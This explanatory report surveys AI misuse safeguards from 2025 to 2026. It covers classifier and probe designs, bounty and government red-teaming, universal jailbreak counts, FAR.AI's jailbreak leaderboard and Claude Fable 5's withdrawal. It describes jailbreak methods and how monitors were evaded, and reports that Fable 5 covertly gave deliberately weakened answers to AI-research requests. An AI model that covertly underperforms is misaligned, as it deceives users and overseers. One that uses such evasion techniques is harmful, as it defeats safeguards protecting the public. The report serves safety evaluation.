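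Training was also difficult because each example has one label for the whole conversation. Two answers may open with the same harmless paragraph before one turns to weapons. Ordinary training would then push the probe towards a probability of 50% for that opening, even though it is harmless in both answers. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted each position in the text in proportion to e^*z̄*, where *z̄* is the averaged score. If one position scores 3 and another −3, the first gets 99.8% of the weight between them. The probe can therefore give the harmless opening a low score and learn mostly from high-scoring passages. A confident false alarm also gets a high weight, so training corrects it strongly.

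The researchers tried the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. When it used activations from every layer of the model, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, nearly as few as with the main classifier, which needs much more compute. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two made different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone or combining two ordinary classifiers.

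The final system uses the probe for everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic on to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines their scores:

combined score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

For example, if the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the combined score is −0.25, meaning the content is slightly more likely to be harmless than harmful. A low classifier score can therefore outweigh a mildly high probe score, though a very high probe score can still prevail.

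These changes account for nearly all of the saving in compute. Removing the small classifier would cut the cascade's compute to 23% of the original, and reducing the traffic sent to the second stage from 10% to 5.5% would cut it further, to about 13%. The final system used about an eighth as much compute as the cascade.

### Comparing the four systems

The table shows how the four systems in the 2026 paper performed. The costs are relative to the last-generation system.

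| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Reported time to find them | Cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13, including 4 universal | 27 hours on average for the universal ones | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2, including 1 universal | 100 hours for the universal one | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 33 hours on average | 27.8% | 0.036% |
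| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 30 hours | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The rate of high-risk vulnerabilities fell from 1.9 per 100,000 attempts with the previous generation to about 0.9 with the exchange classifier and the cascade, and to 0.5 with the final system. The counts were small, so chance could explain part of the fall. The cascade needed less compute than the exchange classifier without being noticeably stronger or weaker.

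In a footnote to the paper, Cunningham and colleagues identify the cascade as the system that experts outside the bounty programme broke with universal jailbreaks. They also describe the cascade's bounty result less precisely than the others. They write that no jailbreak answered every question in detail "similar" to an unguarded model's, which leaves open whether one answered every question with half that detail. For the final system, they explicitly rule out both.

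They report no comparable attack by outside experts on the final system. Its result is based on an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming, less than half the time people spent on the public demo, where the first complete success did not come until the sixth day. The final system's participants had better information and larger rewards, so the hours are not equivalent.

The improvement in false positives also depends on the comparison. Anthropic advertised an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% figure comes from the 2025 paper, which tested different classifiers on a small sample of conversations. Compared with the last-generation system in the table, refusals fell by about a third, and the final system refused slightly more than the two systems before it. The reduction in cost is much clearer. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add only about 1% to the cost of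 running Opus 4.

### Which versions were in use, and how many universal jailbreaks there were

| Version | Use | Universal jailbreaks reported |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2024 | Test only | None |
| Public demo, February 2025 | Test only | 1, and 1 borderline |
| Opus 4 launch, May 2025 | Released | No count |
| Last generation in the 2026 paper | Real traffic | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | Real traffic | 1 |
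| Two-stage cascade | Real traffic | None in the bounty programme, some by outside experts |
| Final system | Real traffic, in a shadow deployment | None by January 2026 |

The final system's refusal rate of 0.05% on "real traffic" probably comes from a period when it was not blocking requests. An appendix to the 2026 paper gives refusal rates from the first week after each system's deployment, which implies that all four ran on users' conversations. But the main text calls the final system's run, from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, a "shadow deployment", which normally means that a system judges real conversations without its decisions affecting anyone. Anthropic's blog post calls that month "deployment". The paper also states that the system "is used to guard" Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it may have started blocking requests by the time the paper came out.

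Anthropic's blog post also seems inconsistent with the paper on universal jailbreaks. In the post, Anthropic mentions one against the first generation of classifiers, found in a bounty programme, while Cunningham and colleagues count four against the last-generation system. The two figures almost certainly come from different tests. The single jailbreak matches the public demo of February 2025, which offered prizes, since the original bounty programme of 2024 found none. The four came from later red-teaming of a version that guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The demo also had four successes, but those took at least 33 hours each, and the four in the paper took 27 on average, so they are separate. Anyone who reads only the blog post would therefore underestimate how often attackers had beaten the older classifiers.

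On 17 February 2026, the month after Anthropic published the final system's results, the UK's AISI reported an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### How many revisions the classifiers took

By the counting rules used here, the record up to January 2026 contains at least two revisions. Anthropic updated the classifiers after the demo, and it introduced the exchange classifier after attackers had exploited the separate checks. Three further changes may also count:

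- the move from instructed to specially trained classifiers, if the partners' attacks prompted it
- the remedies for the jailbreaks found just before the launch of Opus 4, if Anthropic applied them separately from the redesign
- the final system, if it was partly a response to the experts who broke the cascade and not just a way to save money

This puts the count at two to five revisions. The cascade doesn't count, because Anthropic built it to reduce costs. The cheaper version of early 2025 loosened the safeguard. Any unannounced patches would raise the total. Anthropic continued the series later in 2026 with the classifiers for Claude Fable 5.

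The prototype needed no revisions to meet the strictest standard, which requires that a specified attacker find no universal jailbreak. The 183 bounty hunters found none in two months and about 4,700 hours, but the prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic. After Anthropic made the classifiers practical, members of the public broke them within a week. The final system, reached after two to five revisions, met the standard again against bounty hunters who spent about 1,700 hours, and it refused one request in 2,000.

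## What outside testers found from one model to the next, 2025–2026

Anthropic organised most of the tests of its classifiers itself, so the results are of little use for comparing its safeguards with other companies'. UK AISI has attacked models from most of the leading developers. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, has tested several companies' models with the same set of attacks.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

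UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of testing and covers models released up to October 2025. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. Once jailbroken, the models answered almost as accurately as similarly capable models with no safeguards.

The institute attacked the biology safeguards of two leading models released six months apart. An expert broke the older model's safeguards in ten minutes but needed more than seven hours for the newer model's, about 40 times as long.

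The institute measures how long an expert red-teamer takes to find one attack that makes the model comply with most of a set of harmful requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the work of the institute's jailbreaking team, Davies calls this a "pretty rough metric". Red-teamers spent the ten minutes finding and applying a jailbreak that someone else had already published, and the seven hours inventing a new one. If the new jailbreak became public and nobody patched it, the next attacker might also need only ten minutes.

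The comparison may not show one company's progress either, because the institute does not name the models or their developers. According to Davies, recent models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours to break, so much of the gap could come from comparing different companies' models. However, the testers develop better attacks whenever the defences improve, so a model that takes them seven hours to break is probably more resistant than one that took seven hours a year earlier.

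### Why biology was better protected

The time needed to jailbreak a model depended as much on the subject of the request as on the model. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological weapons questions and about ten minutes for other harmful requests.

UK AISI gives two reasons why safeguards are stronger in some subjects than in others. Companies have added monitoring systems that cover only certain subjects, and they have defended biology most heavily. Some kinds of misuse also resemble few harmless requests, so a developer can block them broadly without affecting many legitimate users. Coverage was uneven even within protected subjects, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

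More capable models were not reliably harder to break. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, the set of very hard science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). A more capable model may recognise more tricks, but it can also understand requests in a language or encoding that a weaker monitor cannot read. GPT-4's skill with encodings had made it vulnerable in a similar way.

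### OpenAI's first biology monitors, July 2025

ChatGPT Agent can browse the web and run programs for its user. OpenAI had no definite evidence that the agent could help a beginner create a biological threat, but added stronger safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes several layers of safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons and to give only general answers about research that could serve both peaceful and harmful purposes. A fast classifier then checked whether a text was about biology. If it was, a slower monitor, also a reasoning model, checked whether the answer was safe to show the user. OpenAI also scanned conversations for users to ban. This design helps explain the gap between subjects, because requests about subjects other than biology never reached the slower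 monitor.

OpenAI set the fast classifier to catch at least 95% of biology content. It tested the slower monitor on deliberately difficult examples, including jailbreaks that had gotten past an earlier version. The monitor caught 84% of the harmful examples, and about 35% of the items it flagged were acceptable. OpenAI chose to block some harmless biology content rather than miss more of the dangerous kind.

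UK AISI first attacked an earlier version of ChatGPT Agent's safeguards on OpenAI's o3 model. Over four rounds of attack and repair, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI patched all seven and, when it released the product, still planned to give the institute the updated system for further testing.

Two other groups tested ChatGPT Agent's biology safeguards before release:

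- Sixteen experienced red-teamers with relevant doctorates made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's risk threshold. OpenAI patched some of these and decided on review that the others contained only permitted material.
- FAR.AI spent 40 hours over two weeks and found three attacks that got past some of the layers but not all. It judged the product more resistant than comparable models, but warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and use of tools, which could become a single point of failure.

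The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of UK AISI, found two software vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that it at first thought were useless to an attacker. When it combined them with an attack that hijacked the model, about half its attempts succeeded. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Repairing the biology safeguards took months of repeated testing, perhaps because a classifier's blind spot, unlike a software bug, has no definite location.

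### GPT-5, August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks after ChatGPT Agent and reused the same biology monitors without testing them again, but it changed how it trained the model. Earlier models were trained either to answer a request or to refuse it, whereas GPT-5 was trained to give as much help as it safely could. This approach suits questions that are safe to answer in general terms but dangerous to answer in detail. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that on difficult prompts written by biology experts, GPT-5 gave a safe response 92% of the time without the monitors, compared with 83% for o3.

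UK AISI found several jailbreaks that overcame this training, though the monitor flagged the answers. One jailbreak got past every layer, and OpenAI was still patching it when the system card came out.

FAR.AI spent 80 hours attacking GPT-5 and found one possible way past the whole monitoring system, but using it made the model's answers much worse. OpenAI also hired 19 people with doctorates in biology, who reported 46 possible jailbreaks after about 380 hours. Three reports contained information specific enough to help someone make a weapon, and OpenAI says its monitor would have blocked all three.

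In a larger campaign on the platform of Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, participants made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 successful jailbreaks, about 1%. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and concluded that the monitor would have stopped 58; the other two were grading mistakes. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI assessed the monitor after the attempts were made, and participants who had seen those answers blocked could have changed their attacks.

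In September 2025, OpenAI reported UK AISI's view that the complete system had become substantially stronger since May. The institute could still find universal attacks towards the end, but these required sophisticated techniques, and developing them set off many warnings that would probably have led to a ban. FAR.AI wrote in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that GPT-5's safeguards were stronger than o3's and that its own findings had led to fixes.

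The government testers had advantages that a criminal would lack. OpenAI gave UK AISI its internal policy on biology, the monitor's written reasoning, and versions of the model with some safeguards removed. It also switched off account bans for the testers. In a separate trial, OpenAI sent two days of red-teaming traffic through its normal enforcement process, and staff banned every active red-teamer. An outsider would therefore have needed more time than UK AISI, or many accounts.

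By the counting rules used here, OpenAI had revised its biology safeguards at least five times by the end of that summer, once for each of the four rounds before ChatGPT Agent and once for the jailbreak that beat every layer of GPT-5's safeguards. Counting each universal attack as a separate failure gives eight revisions. Both figures assume that OpenAI finished the last patch, and both exclude repairs to lesser faults.

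### The 2026 models

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with what it called its "strongest set of safeguards to date", after further red-teaming in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, describes a new layer of classifiers that read the internal activations of the two larger models, Sol and Terra, much like the probes in Anthropic's final system. OpenAI says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, applies a remedy and tests again. It kept the same safeguards when it updated the GPT-5.6 models in August.

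The safeguards around the model probably account for more of OpenAI's progress in 2026 than the model's own training. When OpenAI attacked GPT-5.6 Sol without those safeguards, the model resisted about as well as GPT-5.5 did.

The table compares the biology safeguards from one model to the next. The 2026 results come from the leaderboard run by FAR.AI, which used a weaker kind of attacker than UK AISI did.

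| Model | Attacks found | OpenAI's response | Result of later tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | 7 universal attacks over four rounds (UK AISI) | Patched all seven | UK AISI got past every layer again with GPT-5 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1 jailbreak that beat every layer (UK AISI) | Was patching it at release | Universal attacks still possible, but much harder to develop |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | No universal jailbreak among 1,500 prepared attacks (FAR.AI) | None needed for this test | Same result for GPT-5.6 Sol |
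| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | No universal jailbreak among 1,500 prepared attacks (FAR.AI) | None needed for this test | OpenAI reports further improvement in GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards did worse. UK AISI developed a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including long agentic tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI made the safeguards much stricter for GPT-5.6 Sol, and they blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before.

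UK AISI nevertheless found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, some within hours. The security company Penligent, which relays this from the system card, adds that OpenAI reproduced and fixed the reported attacks, but the institute expected further work to find similar ones. The cyber safeguards therefore met standard 1 (the reported attack stops working), but the institute did not expect them to meet standard 2 (later attacks of the same class also fail).

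OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, had new training against jailbreaks. OpenAI describes it as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in long conversations, and reports fewer needless refusals. OpenAI also repeats jailbreaks from earlier test periods on the new model so that old faults don't return unnoticed. Software developers call this regression testing.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard, July 2026

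FAR.AI wanted to know how cheaply someone could jailbreak each company's best model with public techniques. It collected 67 components of known jailbreaks and wrote software to combine them. The software assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

The requests covered five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, the researchers tested the attacks in three stages. They first tried every combination on eight requests per subject, which took 60,000 prompts for each model. Combinations that succeeded on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that again succeeded on at least half went on to the full set of 72. The 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak applied at this last stage.

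An answer counted as a success only if three automated graders found that it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. Compared with human judgements of 600 answers, the graders wrongly counted 2% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 24% of the successful ones. The totals for the weaker models are therefore probably too low.

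| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 in at least one subject. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that an attacker could expect to spend $24 to find one for cyberattacks alone. Both weaker models had refused nearly all the same requests when the researchers asked directly, so their refusal training worked against direct requests but could be bypassed.

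The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would spend. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit. A thousand random combinations all failed, but up to about three in every thousand could still work, and an attacker would have to pay for many failed attempts before finding one.

The previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks in this test. That seems to conflict with UK AISI's six-hour jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI's updates in between may have helped, but the two testers also used different methods. The *AI Security Leaderboard* used only attacks fixed in advance, because attacks that adapt to the model's responses cost too much to run at this scale. The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also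 looked strong against fixed attacks.

OpenAI may have had another small advantage. FAR.AI had been testing OpenAI's safeguards since 2025, so OpenAI could already have fixed weaknesses to some of the toolkit's techniques. Such fixes would be real improvements, but they would make the result a less independent test.

In a mid-July 2026 test, the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 held against an attacker who combined public techniques and made 1,500 attempts without adapting them. The safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not.

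### An old jailbreak for a new DeepSeek model

The Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes its models' weights for anyone to download and run. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) describes FAR.AI's attacks on one of these models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model refused every harmful request that the testers made directly.

The testers then tried a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on the new model, succeeding on 100% of the requests, which covered weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. Using it took about 15 minutes. Two other attacks, which took 45 and 150 minutes, each succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and programming, so the forbidden answers it gave were also useful.

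The researchers accessed the model through DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have added a classifier. DeepSeek could also have trained the new model against a public jailbreak for the old one. Its inability to patch copies that people have already downloaded therefore does not explain the failure. By the rules used here, the lineage from V3.2 to V4-Pro has no confirmed revision and did not meet even standard 1.

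A later version shows little sign of change. Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics* reports that the version labelled 0813 refused none of 840 cybersecurity tasks. Fireworks sells access to the model and presents the lack of refusals as an advantage. The tasks come from a test of technical skill, and many security professionals would want a model to do them, so the result is weak evidence about how the model responds to criminals.

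### Does investment matter more than time?

UK AISI attributes a safeguard's strength mostly to the effort and resources the developer puts into it. FAR.AI likewise describes the strongest safeguards as the product of more than a year of steady investment. If safeguards simply improved with each generation of models, newer models should be harder to break regardless of who made them.

Outside testers found that newer models were not always harder to jailbreak. Grok 4.5 came out after GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but was far easier to jailbreak, and it improved on Grok 4.3 only in biology. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was vulnerable to a jailbreak that had worked on its predecessor.

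Work on one kind of protection also seems to do little for others. Google had been training Gemini against prompt injection since 2025, with measurable gains, but common jailbreaks still worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The clearest case is the model whose safeguards held for five hours on biology and ten minutes on everything else. The company, the model and the testers were the same, so neither time nor general capability can explain the difference. The subject might explain part of it, since biological weapons questions are easier to separate from legitimate ones.

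OpenAI's cyber safeguards suggest that how well a safeguard holds depends partly on its subject. The company made its cyber safeguards much stricter for GPT-5.6, and UK AISI still broke them in every round of testing. They are newer than the biology safeguards, so they may yet become as strong. But security professionals looking for flaws to fix ask much the same questions as criminals who want to exploit them, so a developer cannot block those questions as broadly as questions about enhancing a virus.

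The evidence that investment strengthens safeguards is also incomplete, because neither UK AISI nor FAR.AI measured what any company spent on them. They inferred spending from the layers of safeguards that companies describe and from how their own work with developers went. The companies with the strongest results also let outsiders attack their prototypes repeatedly, so the benefit may have come from finding and repairing failures more than from the spending itself. These two effects are almost impossible to separate in OpenAI's case, because the company learned what to repair from UK AISI's attacks.

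Technical progress may also be a cause. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, was until recently pessimistic about defending models against determined misuse. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Gleave, links his change of view partly to the rise of models that reason before they answer. OpenAI's slower biology monitor is one of these models, so developers could not have built the same safeguard in 2023, even with a generous budget.

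Time still matters, because a developer can repair only the failures that someone has found. When FAR.AI tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's biology monitors had each been through about a year of attacks and repairs. A developer that starts later might need less time. The *AI Security Leaderboard* argues that the necessary defences are already public and that other companies could copy them.

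xAI's later models offer a first, rough test of that argument. F5 Labs, the research arm of a network security company, publishes a monthly index of how well models resist common attacks, on which higher scores are better. In July 2026, F5 Labs (2026) gave Grok 4.3 a score of 16.25, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.08. In August, Grok 4.5 entered the index at the bottom. A later edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* puts Grok 4.7, at its high setting, in third place with 93.31.

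Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 93.08 to 98.00 between the July and later editions, so differences of a few points may mean little. The 77-point rise from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.7 is too large to dismiss that way. If it reflects better safeguards, xAI closed most of the gap on common attacks within months, and a company that starts late does not need to repeat the whole year of work. The index does not measure how well Grok 4.7 would withstand an expert who spends seven hours developing a new attack.

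## Claude Fable 5's safeguards, June to December 2026

The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release in June 2026, following a report of a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic tightened those safeguards before bringing the model back, then loosened them in steps until November. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in mid-July, about two weeks after the model returned. Few other safeguards have public dates and reasons for both tightening and loosening.

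### A strict start

Anthropic released the model on 9 June in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Claude Fable 5 was the same model with stronger safeguards, and anyone could use it. Anthropic had kept an earlier model of this class from the public since April while it worked on safeguards strong enough for a general release. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of people working on the cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

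Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user got a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback and says it happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A fallback annoys users less than a refusal, which makes it easier for a developer to block too many requests.

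Anthropic's earlier biology classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to weapons. Fable 5's classifiers blocked most questions about biology and chemistry, because Anthropic was no longer sure that blocking the narrow set was enough. It had found that Mythos 5 could predict how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

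Before release, bounty hunters spent more than 1,000 hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Another outside partner combined harmful cybersecurity requests with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. UK AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing but had not completed one by the launch.

### Hidden limits on AI research, reversed in a day

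Anthropic had also restricted Fable 5's help with building advanced language models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the model gave deliberately weakened answers to such requests without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed the restriction in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

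Researchers found the paragraph within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Late on Wednesday 10 June, the company announced that it would openly send these requests to Opus 4.8 instead, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

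This change made the limits visible but neither tightened nor loosened them, and no attacker had prompted it. It still matters for the public record because outsiders cannot measure the false positives of a hidden safeguard or notice when its developer revises it.

### The jailbreak that Anthropic disputed

Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator announced on X that Fable 5 was "liberated". Pliny described using several AI agents to write the prompts and posted screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives.

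In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. It also said that Pliny had coaxed the model past its own refusals, a known weakness of nearly all language models, but had not bypassed the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses. A wider review of recent traffic found no sign that anyone had bypassed them.

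Refusal training is also a safeguard, so by the definition used here Pliny may well have jailbroken one layer of the system. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether the answers were dangerous, because the evidence is Pliny's screenshots and Anthropic's own assessment of them. Anthropic announced no change in response, so the episode does not add to the count of revisions.

### Amazon's report and the export controls

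Fable 5 went offline because of a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way to prompt the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of the report and applied export controls to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Friday 12 June.

The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

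Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed none of the abilities that made Mythos 5 dangerous.

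AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* sets out a case for government intervention. Anthropic had judged the version without safeguards too risky for the public. If people could easily jailbreak Fable 5, they would have much the same model, and the government could reasonably treat that as a foreseeable threat to national security. A week before the launch, President Trump had already signed an executive order asking companies to hand over new models 30 days before general release.

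Anthropic tested the answers that Amazon had obtained, but the case for intervention depends on what else the technique could have unlocked. An attacker who can get one forbidden answer out of a strong model may be able to get a worse one with the same method, even if weaker models can match the first answer. Anthropic says the technique gave access to only one kind of borderline behaviour. It also says that CAISI, the government's testers, tried the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That supports Anthropic's view, although the public has CAISI's opinion only through Anthropic.

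### The safety margin

Anthropic's description of the bypass as minor depends on how it sets its classifiers. After the model returned, Anthropic published a document that sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers were meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block, until Anthropic can better check who is asking |
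| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, security training | Allow |

The safety margin, the probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks anyway, covers much of the low-risk category and some of the benign one.

Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100, and the requests the developer wants to stop score 60 or more. If the classifier blocks everything from 60 up, an attacker who can disguise requests to score 15 points lower can get through requests that would otherwise score up to 74. If it blocks everything from 40 up, the same disguise only helps with requests that would otherwise score between 40 and 54, which are probably harmless. A harmful request that starts at 60 still scores 45 and stays blocked.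 However, the classifier now also blocks every honest user whose request scores between 40 and 59.

Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The company distinguishes two kinds of non-universal jailbreak. A minor jailbreak bypasses the safeguards for requests within the margin, or sometimes for ambiguous requests beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour. Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor.

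The vulnerabilities in Amazon's report fit that description well because other models could find them too, but the exploit fits less well. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk dual use and says that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits, so the classifiers should have stopped this answer. Anthropic argues that it was minor because every other model it tested could write the same code. That is a good reason to think the answer did little harm, but the classifiers still missed something outside the margin.

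### A new classifier and the return on 1 July

Anthropic worked with the government on the new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic says that when the technique isn't blocked, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

When a request is blocked, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's comparison, so for this technique the repair may mainly have changed which model helps the user. The repair would matter more if someone used the technique to look for flaws that only Fable 5 could find.

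Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards, because Anthropic knew who would be using it. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

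The new classifier was only part of the settlement that ended the export controls. According to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). It is therefore unclear how much the classifier did to end the controls.

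Some users thought the model had got worse while it was unavailable. The blogger paddo (2026) recalls in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that an outside benchmarking company took a day to find that the model was unchanged but a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The dispute over Amazon's report was partly about terminology, since companies and governments had no shared way to describe a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft has five levels of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four factors and add the scores to find its level.

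| Factor | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of use | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It took months of specialist work, or the finder kept it secret | It is already public |

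Capability gain counts for more than the other factors because a capability gain score of zero ends the assessment at CJS-0. Reviewers can raise the final level if the sum seems too low for the real danger, but they cannot lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. In the example, someone jailbreaks a model at that time and gets it to find the flaw before anyone else. The jailbreak would score high on capability gain, because no other tool could do this, and zero on breadth if it worked only on Log4Shell. It would score high on ease of use if it needed only one prompt, and zero on discoverability if its finder told only the developer. The total might fall in the middle of the scale. Reviewers could then raise it, because Anthropic lists a new critical flaw in widely deployed software as a reason to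 do so.

The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today, even though the model would respond in the same way. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero, and it no longer matters how easy or well known the technique is.

That bypass would also be CJS-0, judging by the answers in Amazon's report, since weaker models could reproduce all of them. The draft scale therefore turns the defence Anthropic made in June into a general rule. Anthropic had an obvious interest in such a rule, though Amazon, whose researchers reported the bypass, is one of its partners in the draft. Under the rule, the same jailbreak gets a lower score as publicly available weaker models improve, even though an attacker can do as much damage with it as before.

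Anthropic plans to use the severity levels to decide how fast to react to a jailbreak. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that someone is using against power grids, it would start deploying temporary measures as soon as it confirmed the severity. It also opened a programme for researchers to report cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 and began creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

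### The claim of 24 July

A claim that someone had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 appeared on 24 July. Neither Anthropic nor any independent tester is known to have confirmed it.

Anthropic came closest to replying on 1 September, when it released the next version of the model. *Made with Fable 5.1* does not mention the claim, but it states that the company had found no evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak" for Fable 5 or its successor. This does not rule out a universal jailbreak, because breadth is only one of four factors on the draft scale. A universal jailbreak could fall short of critical if, for instance, it was hard to use. In June, Anthropic had said more plainly that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for the model. The jailbreak claim is not counted here, but it is a reason not to describe Fable 5's first safeguards as unbroken.

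### Loosening the biology classifier, 7 August

Anthropic started with a very broad biology classifier because refining it first would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. Harmful and useful work in biology often begin the same way. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

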